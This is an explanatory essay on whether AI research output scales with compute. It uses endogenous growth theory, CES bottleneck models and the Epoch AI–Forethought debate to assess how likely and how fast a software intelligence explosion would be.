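# Does research output scale with compute? The evidence behind models of accelerating AI progress

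## What compute does in AI research, and why forecasts depend on it

Compute, or computing power, is the arithmetic that computer chips perform. It can be measured as a rate (operations per second, written FLOP/s) or as a total (the number of operations a task takes, written FLOP). AI developers use compute to build their systems, to run them, and to research how to build better ones. That research used to need people, and a company could buy chips much faster than it could hire good researchers. AI systems now do part of the research, and many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that they will do nearly all of it. A company that wanted more ideas could then buy more chips, because nearly all its researchers would be AI systems running on them.

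A company that doubles its chips might get twice as many ideas, a smaller increase, or none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later, roughly a seventeenfold increase. That doesn't imply seventeen times as many ideas, in part because many of the chips aren't used for research. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and a smaller share went to research and development than in 2024. Even for the chips used in research, the gain in ideas depends on what the company does with them.

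### Three uses of compute

Training compute builds a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. Inference compute runs a finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own research. Experiment compute tests research ideas, usually by training smaller models with and without a change and comparing them.

A hypothetical project shows how AI research uses inference, experiment and training compute. A company is about to train a flagship model with 10²⁶ FLOP and wants a better filter for the web text in its training data. It assigns the problem to a hundred AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running code. Each agent does the equivalent of one working day, reading old results, proposing filters and writing the programs. If a day's work takes 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write)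 and each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, the agents use 10¹⁹ FLOP of inference compute in total. They propose forty filters worth trying. The company tests these by training forty small models, each with a thousandth of the flagship's compute, and then retests the best five with a fiftieth of the flagship's compute each. The tests use 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of experiment compute. The company then uses the best filter in the flagship run, which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

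With these numbers, the experiments use over a million times as much compute as the thinking behind them. The numbers are made up, and agents that reread long files would narrow the gap, but even if it shrank a thousandfold, the experiments would still use most of the compute. Some other research, such as making software run faster, may need hardly any compute for experiments.

If the company doubles its chips and puts all the new ones into the flagship run, it gets a better model but no new ideas. If it uses them to run two hundred agents, it may get eighty filters, though some will be near copies of others, and it will have no extra chips to test them on. If it doubles its experiment compute, it can test eighty filters (if the agents have eighty worth testing) or test the same forty on larger models and trust the results more.

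Inference compute can also go into making each AI researcher think for longer. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and run experiments, ran Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 as the researcher at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model could not sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The measure of success was a compute multiplier, roughly how much compute the researcher's improvements save, and it rose with the number of tokens across the four settings. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can therefore choose between running more AI researchers and having each one think for longer.

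Little is known about how AI companies divide their compute, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. But Epoch AI had estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The two sources may distinguish experiments from training runs differently. Better data would have to come from the companies, but Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic company reporting on how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI systems.

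### Efficiency, effective compute and research output

A good filter lets the company reach the same model quality with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, is how much useful AI work a fixed amount of physical compute yields with current software. If the new filter halves the FLOP needed to match the old model, *A* has doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by *A*, so a company that doubles its chips and triples *A* has six times the effective compute. These factors get large quickly, so people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A hundredfold rise is two orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's seventeenfold rise in chips is about 1.2.

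*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses separate efficiency terms for training and running a model because the two can improve at different speeds. Efficiency in running models most directly determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips supports. With more efficient training, the same chips can produce a more capable model.

It is not known precisely how fast training and running AI models are becoming more efficient. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, or slightly more than sixfold a year. They also cite a 9-fold to 900-fold annual fall in the price of running models, depending on the level of performance, which is partly due to cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence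 Explosion*, notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude between sources.

Most of this literature defines research output as the proportional growth of *A* per unit of time, so a laboratory that multiplies *A* by six in each of two years has produced the same output in both. This definition is convenient for equations, but it leaves out much of what research produces, including models that can do things no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how to weigh such gains against savings in compute. Treating these gains and savings as interchangeable has odd consequences. For example, Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that a large enough number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

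Another problem is that software and hardware have improved together. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly reduces the compute needed at large training scales but reduces it fairly little at small ones. Part of the past growth in *A* may therefore have depended on the growth in chips, and a company whose chips stayed fixed might not have seen it. Chan and colleagues expect this to make research effort look more productive than it would be with fixed compute. They also list omissions that have the opposite effect, such as improvements made to a model after its main training run.

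Companies can measure activity more easily than research output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a real gain in one kind of work leads to a smaller gain in overall progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times in engineering but only 1.15 or 1.2 times in AI progress as a whole, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one of several sources of progress.

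### The feedback loop

Unlike most research, AI research produces something that can itself do research. A better AI system does more research tasks, or does them faster or more cheaply, so the same chips supply more research labour. That labour produces better software, and the company puts the improved system to work on the next round almost at once. A loop that runs through better chips is slower, because manufacturing the chips and building the data centres takes years. Forecasters therefore focus mostly on the case in which physical compute stays fixed and only software improves. If progress in that case keeps speeding up, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

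The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), turned this idea into equations in which money buys artificial computer scientists and their number determines how fast computing gets cheaper. He found that the size of this research community became infinite within a finite time, which he took as a sign that the equations would break down first. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a simpler version in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), in which computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. He also doubted his starting assumption, because much new knowledge makes older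 knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it.

A loop of this kind does not always accelerate. Suppose each doubling of *A* lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If each doubling takes less than twice the work of the last one, the doublings arrive faster and faster. If each takes more than twice the work, they slow down, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

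*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the company could also use extra effective compute to run fewer but smarter AI researchers, or to let each one reason for longer, instead of running more of them. Equations that count only the number of AI researchers describe what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls an "efficiency explosion". He regards these equations as something of a lower bound, since a developer could always choose to pursue greater intelligence too.

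People call the loop "recursive self-improvement" but mean different things by it. Some mean any feedback from AI systems to AI research, which already exists. Others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI development that needs no people. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoid it as a technical term for that reason and ask how strong the feedback is. In their view, which is not necessarily METR's, the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

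### What would have to be known

What the company with twice the chips gets for its money depends on three unknowns. The first is how much research labour a unit of compute supplies. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on tasks with an eight-hour limit, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher-day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives their rough estimate of 20 million researchers, and their range is 2 million to 200 million.

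The estimate of 20 million researchers refers to future AI systems. It assumes that a system as good as a human expert will need about as much compute to run as today's systems do, and that all the chips now serving customers will be used for research. The compute needed for a researcher-day may also depend on the length of the job. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises by how long they take a person. The fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose with that time. If a month-long project takes far more than thirty times the tokens of a one-day task, 20 million is too high for the research that matters most.

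Another unknown is how fast ideas get harder to find. AI research has already used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's work, as the two hundred agents did with their near-identical filters. Chan and colleagues argue that extra labour must matter a good deal, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of adding researchers. If the best ideas come first, a tenfold cut in researchers would slow progress more than a tenfold increase would speed it up.

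The last unknown is whether labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu give arguments on both sides. More labour could produce better ideas, more careful designs and small trials that make the large ones more informative, so that a company learns more from the same chips. But ideas must eventually be tested, and the tests that matter may need a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that compute requirements doubled each year among those that took significant resources to develop. Some of that rise may reflect the growing supply of chips, so it does not settle how much compute researchers needed. In the invented project, the answer depends on how well the agents can judge a filter before anyone trains a model with it. If they can't judge it at all,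 the number of filters tested depends on the experiment chips alone, and another hundred agents would only lengthen the queue. If they can reliably pick the five filters worth testing out of the forty, the first round of experiments needs an eighth of the compute.

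## Growth theory: from a population of researchers to a stock of chips

Most models of AI-driven research borrow their equations from economists, who wrote them to explain why countries get richer. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes ideas from other goods. Any number of factories can use the same design, but two firms can't use the same hour of an engineer's time. Economists call goods like the design nonrival. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a disk drive and builds it with one factory and 100 workers. A second factory and another 100 workers double the firm's output of storage with no further engineering. If the firm had also spent twice as many hours on the design and got a drive with 50% more capacity, its output would have tripled. A better training algorithm is also nonrival, because a company that finds one can use it on every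 chip it owns.

Romer then needed an equation for how fast new ideas arrive. He chose

dA/dt = δ · H · A

Here A is the stock of designs, dA/dt is the number of new designs added per unit of time, H is the total skill of the people doing research, and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are. A is on the right-hand side because researchers learn from earlier designs, so an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer did a century ago. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of δ · H. Doubling the number of equally skilled researchers therefore doubles the growth rate of technology, which stays at that level for as long as they work.

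Romer acknowledged that he made research output proportional to A largely because it simplified the algebra, and that unbounded growth was more of an assumption than a result. He thought only data could show whether research opportunities were running out.

### Growth with more and more people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combined an equation of this kind with Malthus's idea that technology limits how many people the land can support. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. If so, the growth rate of the population should be proportional to its size. Kremer's data start a million years ago, with about 125,000 people and growth of 0.0003% a year. By the 1960s there were over three billion people and growth was 2% a year. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half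 a percentage point more annual growth. The ancient figures are rough, but Kremer relied less on them in a second test, which compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

Growth of this shape reaches infinity on a particular date. Kremer recounts that three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted such a curve in 1960 and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow in the 1970s, and the population stopped following the curve. In Kremer's explanation, technology eventually improved faster than the population could grow, so incomes rose, and richer people had fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made population growth accelerate.

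By then Romer's equation was in trouble too. If the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number keeps rising, then the growth rate should keep rising as well. Growth in income per person did rise during the nineteenth century, from about 0.5% to 2% a year, but Kremer notes that it certainly did not rise by another 1.5 points in the twentieth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found Romer's prediction inconsistent with the record of industrialised countries and proposed a modified equation. In the general form that AI forecasters now use, the idea production function is

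dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers. The duplication parameter λ is the percentage rise in the pace of progress from having 1% more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work. The difficulty parameter β is the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% rise in the level of technology, A. Romer's equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. If β is between 0 and 1, old ideas still help researchers find new ones, but not enough for a fixed group of researchers to keep the growth rate up. If β is above 1, a fixed group adds a smaller absolute amount to A each year.

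Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

As A rises, the last factor falls, so the growth rate of A can stay constant only if L rises fast enough to compensate. That requires λ times the growth rate of L to equal β times the growth rate of A. In the long run, A therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, a ratio called the returns to research, r. If r is 0.8 and the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, technology grows by 4% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows but never stops. With β at 0.5, for example, each doubling of A then takes 41% longer than the one before.

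In this theory, which is much less optimistic than Romer's, moving a larger share of the population into research would make people permanently richer but would not permanently raise the growth rate (Jones 1998, *Growth*). Jones also describes rival models in which a larger population produces a wider range of products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and growth can continue without population growth. But he shows that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, Romer's runaway growth returns, and if it rises faster, growth depends on the population again. An AI company might still do something similar for a while. If it doubled its AI researchers and spread them over twice as many products, each product would improve at the same speed as before. Models with a single A leave out this possibility.

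The long-run formula also gives a quick way to estimate r, by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of the number of researchers. Kremer does a version of this for the whole economy. From 2% productivity growth, 1% population growth and the historical relation between population and its growth, he gets values equivalent to λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r = 2. This figure is little use for AI because it treats the whole population as researchers and the modern period as a steady state. It also depends on which index of technology is used for A. If one index rises as the square of another, it doubles twice as often, and its r is twice as high.

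### Replacing people with chips

In the AI version of the model, the unit of A is no longer a free choice. The number of AI researchers is the compute that runs them multiplied by the efficiency of their software:

L = C · A

Ord cites *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) as a recent example of this substitution, and notes that Solomonoff and Moravec made it decades earlier. The substitution assumes that AI systems do all the research, and it leaves out experiments, which need chips of their own.

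The substitution restores the feedback that Kremer's farmers had and that modern economies lost. Better technology again produces more researchers, and nobody has to wait for children to grow up. But the feedback is weaker in one respect. With land's share of output at a third, which Kremer considers a generous figure, doubling technology let the land support eight times as many people. Doubling *A* gives an AI company only twice as many researchers. Kremer's model accelerates whenever r is above one third, while the AI model needs a higher value, which follows from putting C · A in place of L:

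growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With *C* fixed, the sign of the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate of *A* changes. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement in software raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If they are equal, *A* grows exponentially.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, a rise of about 7%. Doubling *C* multiplies it by 2^0.6, a rise of about 52%. A company that doubles its chips therefore has twice as many AI researchers but makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. That increase is immediate, whereas software has to double about six times to produce the same increase.

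The table shows how long it takes to make software about a thousand times more efficient (ten doublings), assuming a fixed stock of chips and a first doubling that takes six months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 71% | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 60 months |
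| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 84 months |

In theory, a process with r = 1.2 reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, while one with r = 0.8 slows down forever. But over the first thousandfold improvement, the two differ by less than a factor of two. Having a large r affects growth far more than merely crossing 1 does. This matters when using measured values of r, because they are imprecise. One estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

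That estimate appears in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which also has the simplest illustration of the loop. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 50% more papers than the last, the doublings keep getting shorter and the total time comes to eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half. Forethought calls this second case a "fizzle", but progress can still be fast. In another of its examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, and AI software becomes about thirty times better in a little under a year.

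These examples leave out duplicated work, which in effect sets λ to 1. With r fixed at 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last when λ is 1, 93% when λ is 0.6, and 97% when λ is 0.3. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β.

### When the stock of chips grows

Real companies keep buying chips. If r is below 1, the growth of compute can offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/(β−λ) times the growth rate of compute. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, this multiple is 4. If compute doubles once a year, *A* doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold rise.

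The high multiple comes from the feedback. Suppose a company doubles its research workforce once, with the same λ and β. If the researchers are people, *A* eventually ends up about 1.7 times as high as it otherwise would. If they are AI systems and the company doubles its chips, *A* eventually ends up sixteen times as high, because each gain in software lets the chips run more researchers, who find further gains. Either doubling immediately raises the pace of progress by only 32%.

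The multiple is also very sensitive to r. It can be rewritten as r/(1−r), which is 1 when r is 0.5, 4 when r is 0.8 and 9 when r is 0.9. A forecaster unsure whether r is 0.8 or 0.9 is therefore unsure by more than a factor of two about the long-run growth rate of AI software, even if they know the growth of compute exactly. If r is above 1, there is no steady growth rate.

### Two research fields that feed each other

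AI systems could work on chip design as well as on software. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study feedback loops in networks of innovation, where progress in one field speeds up others. Two fields are enough to show the basic logic. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *H* now be the computing power of each chip. The number of chips is fixed, AI systems do the research in both fields, and a constant share of these systems works on each field.

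Better software and better chips each make more AI researchers available to both fields. Suppose the returns to research, r, are 0.8 for software and 0.3 for hardware. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone. But when cumulative research effort doubles, software becomes 1.74 times as efficient and chips become 1.23 times as powerful. The number of AI researchers depends on the product of the two, which rises by a factor of 2.14. The workforce has more than doubled, so the next doubling of effort takes less time than this one did.

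With two fields, growth accelerates if their returns add up to more than 1. Even when they don't, the second field can greatly speed up progress in the first. If r is 0.8 for software and 0.1 for hardware, and the company adds chips at a steady rate, software efficiency grows eight times as fast as the number of chips. Without hardware research, it would grow four times as fast.

Other fields count only if their results feed back into AI research in some way. AI systems might make rapid progress in drug design, for example, but new drugs would not let the company run more AI researchers, except very indirectly by earning money for chips. Adding returns across fields also ignores delays. Feedback through chips is the slower kind because some changes in chip manufacturing take decades, so two fields can meet the condition for acceleration and still take many years to accelerate.

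### How long one round takes

In all of these equations, an improvement in software immediately supplies more research labour. Ord argues that this feature, more than the size of the improvements, produces infinite growth in the standard models.

Ord writes the standard model as dA/dt = k · A^r, where his r is 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, Ord's exponent is 1.1, while λ/β is 1.2. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the condition for acceleration is the same. In this model, any growth faster than exponential also reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from raising A to a power, and that other equations behave differently.

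His first example is

dA/dt = A · log A

The growth rate of A is then log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A grows only exponentially. With natural logarithms, A squares every 0.69 units of time, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Each squaring takes the same time, so A never reaches infinity. The general test for a singularity is to add up the time needed for each small increase in A as A rises to infinity. There is a singularity if the total is finite, and for A · log A the total is infinite.

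An equation like this could hold if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the number of colleagues, perhaps because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord considers this a narrow case, since duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily make growth slower than the equation implies.

Growth stays finite in many more cases when improvements come in separate rounds. In each round, an AI system helps to design a better one, which is trained and tested before it starts work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds A² to it. A grows to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10¹³, but it is still finite after any number of rounds. If A instead grows continuously, following dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, it reaches infinity halfway through the first round.

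A singularity requires rounds to shorten towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they never get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any date, and a singularity is impossible however much each round adds. In Solomonoff's model, the rounds shorten quickly enough. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, even though the rounds shorten towards zero. Moravec noticed that it is enough for the speed of successive generations of machines to rise with the square of the generation number, but that a rise in direct proportion to it is too slow.

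Ord turns this into a theorem for growth in rounds. There is a singularity if and only if infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and A grows without bound over those rounds. Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round of one process takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, while the nth round of a second process takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process has a singularity, because the round times of the first add up to infinity.

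The theorem is correct, but the example also shows that knowing whether a process has a singularity may tell us little about the growth that matters. If both processes start with A equal to 1, the first passes 10⁶⁰⁰ within four rounds, or about two units of time, while the second is still below 100 after fifty units, halfway to its singularity. Ord accepts that his categories describe what happens as A or time approaches infinity and may not apply to a process that stops earlier. They are more useful as a reason to distrust the standard model's vertical asymptote than as a way to tell dangerous growth from safe growth. Ord himself notes that a constant tenfold speed-up, without any acceleration, would bring a decade of human progress every year.

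His more useful conclusion for forecasting is that somebody should measure generation times. Redesigning the program around a model (its prompts and tools) can take seconds, a new training method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops probably run out of improvements quickly if the slow parts don't change. Better software may shorten the slow parts. If training efficiency doubles, a company can train a model of the old size in half the time, but the round is no shorter if the company instead trains a more capable model in the same time.

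Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can shorten towards zero, and plausible that each round improves A by a roughly constant proportion. In that case, progress in an intelligence explosion would start out exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI systems take over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, and would finally level off as A nears some limit. A company in the accelerating phase could see its software improve by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% after that. Fitting the standard model to those figures would give a curve that reaches infinity, but they are equally consistent with growth that never does. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period are only weak evidence of what comes later, because the outcome depends on how research returns and generation times change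 as A rises further.

### Do many weak researchers equal one strong one?

The equation L = C · A treats every improvement in AI software as an increase in the number of researchers. Adding researchers together goes back to Romer, who measured skill in years of education and training and summed it over everyone doing research, so five people with four years of training each count as much in total as one person with twenty. Romer said he made research output proportional to total skill mainly for convenience. This assumption may cause little error in a model of a national economy, where the mix of skills changes slowly. It is a much stronger assumption for AI systems, whose abilities can change a great deal from one year to the next.

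Forethought has a reasonable defence. It counts an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output by as much as doubling their efficiency would. This requires only that some number of extra copies of the old system would have helped as much as the new system does, even if that number is very large. Forethought considers the possibility that the first AI systems able to automate all AI research will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would still do the work of a few thousand experts, and efficiency gains would reduce the compute they needed.

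Such a number may not exist. If some step in a research project is beyond the old system however long it works, no number of copies can match a system that can take that step. Ord raises a related doubt about effective compute as a measure of progress. Much recent training depends on tasks whose answers a program can check, so even unlimited compute might not produce a system that excels at tasks where there is no clean way to rate answers. *A* would then go to infinity in the equation, even though the system still lacked abilities that the research required.

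Even when extra copies can substitute for skill, the exchange rate need not be one for one. If every AI researcher on a project becomes twice as productive, with no increase in duplicated work, research output doubles. To double output by adding copies instead, the company would need 3.2 times as many researchers when λ is 0.6, and 5.7 times as many when λ is 0.4. A model that counts a doubling of individual productivity as a doubling of headcount therefore understates the feedback. This supports Ord's view that models of efficiency alone give something of a lower bound, but it does not support the idea that enough copies can replace any amount of skill.

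Kremer's reason for expecting more people to have more ideas also applies only partly to copies of an AI model. In his model, the number of people lucky or smart enough to invent something grows in proportion to the population. More copies of an AI model make more attempts, so some will get lucky. But they all have the same underlying abilities, so the millionth copy will be no more gifted than the first. Varying their instructions or running several different models should help somewhat. To get a better researcher than any it has, a company must use its chips to train a more capable model, or find out how much better its existing models do when they think for longer.

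## Theory of bottlenecks: when more AI researchers do not mean more results

The growth models so far count thinking as the only input to research. They can't describe a company that doubles its AI researchers but has no spare chips on which to test their ideas. That needs two inputs: cognitive labour *L*, which is the thinking that people or AI systems do, and experiment compute *K*. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

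F = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*F* is research effort, and it replaces *L* in the idea production function. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much experiments matter compared with thinking. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which means that if compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. The formula assumes that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes, so economists call it the constant-elasticity (CES) formula.

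Suppose the weights are equal and *K* and *L* both start at 1, so that *F* is also 1. If σ is 0.5 and *K* stays fixed, ten times as much labour raises *F* to 1.8, a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, and no amount raises it to 2. The table shows the results for other values of σ, again with *K* fixed.

| σ | ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
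| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.9 | 17 | 56 | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The last row is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the formula becomes F = K^a · L^(1−a). Adding labour then has diminishing returns, but output has no upper limit as labour grows.

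The rows are nearly the same for small changes. Doubling labour raises effort by 38% if σ is 0.71 and by 41% if σ is 1, so it is hard to tell from ordinary business data whether effort has a hard ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weight *a*. If *a* is 0.25 instead of 0.5, effort can rise 32-fold rather than 5.7-fold when σ is 0.71. If researchers duplicate one another's work, progress speeds up by less than effort does. With λ at 0.6, 32 times the effort makes progress only 8 times as fast.

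### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* applies the formula to a software intelligence explosion. If thinking were the only input, Epoch AI would consider an explosion about as likely as not. But it thinks experiments matter too, partly because, of the software fields it compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. That coincidence suggests that experiments help, but not how well labour could replace them, so Epoch AI borrows an estimate from a study of manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. With a value that low, it argues, an explosion would fizzle out before software efficiency improved tenfold.

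Epoch AI gives no derivation, but the formula leads to a similar figure. Suppose AI systems do all the thinking, so that 1% more efficient software supplies 1% more labour. Progress accelerates only if the extra labour speeds it up more than harder ideas slow it down, so 1% more labour must raise effort by more than 1/r %. With equal weights and equal inputs, it raises effort by 0.5%, so r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If r is 3 and σ is 0.71, progress accelerates until software is 5.7 times as efficient, then slows down.

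Epoch AI also points out that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with AI tools, without dramatically accelerating science. It calls its evidence low-quality and accepts that σ might be 1 or more in AI research, but considers an explosion unlikely by default.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that the manufacturing figure is a poor guide. Such estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. This objection is sound, because the rows of the table differ so little after one doubling. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around their most abundant input. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking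 AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That is more speculative, since finding the best way to organise research may itself take experiments.

Manufacturing data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. This is only a guess from a small group, but a sixfold gain would exceed the ceiling of 5.7.

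Another reply is that the ceilings are implausibly low. With equal weights, published estimates of σ for the wider economy imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could make AI progress only about 2 to 100 times as fast. Forethought asked AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, and finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every layer of the software. Manufacturing has no close equivalent to these options, which is a good reason to expect a higher ceiling for AI research. It is weaker evidence about σ, because a lower weight on experiments would also raise the ceiling.

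Perhaps the most important reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so their number stays fixed. Forethought objects that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of such experiments must have fallen over the past decade without slowing progress. But a single company can keep its number of large experiments constant by expanding its research budget along with its training runs, so a comparison with the whole world's chips doesn't rule out the sceptic's view.

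Three weeks after Forethought's reply, Epoch AI published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), which bears on small experiments but doesn't address the reply point by point. Erdil thinks most important software innovations work only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them. He also expects a shortage of data to hold back progress.

Forethought adds that there may be several routes to better AI, such as better tools around existing models or models that generate their own training data, and that a company needs only one that takes little compute. This helps if one such route can produce enough progress on its own, but if each soon stops yielding gains, the company will have to return to large experiments. A further argument is that unlimited AI researchers could do the arithmetic of an experiment themselves instead of running it. This shows only that labour can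 replace experiments in principle, because AI researchers also run on chips, and working through an experiment in words would take far more computing than running it.

Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0 (a σ between 0.83 and 1) and says that values in this range give similar results until labour has risen about 100,000-fold. The results differ well before then, since a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 10 if ρ is −0.2 and by 32 if ρ is 0. A larger problem is that, with equal weights and a fixed number of experiments, r must exceed 2 at either value before progress accelerates. The case for an early explosion therefore depends less on the exact value of ρ than on whether better software reduces the compute each experiment needs.

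The two sides disagree less in their probability estimates than in their arguments. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. Erdil gives about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration lasting at least a few months in the next decade, while compute at most doubles, and calls his own arguments "not very strong". These estimates are for different events, however. If software efficiency normally rises sixfold a year, Forethought's scenario requires a bit over six times the normal pace for a whole year.

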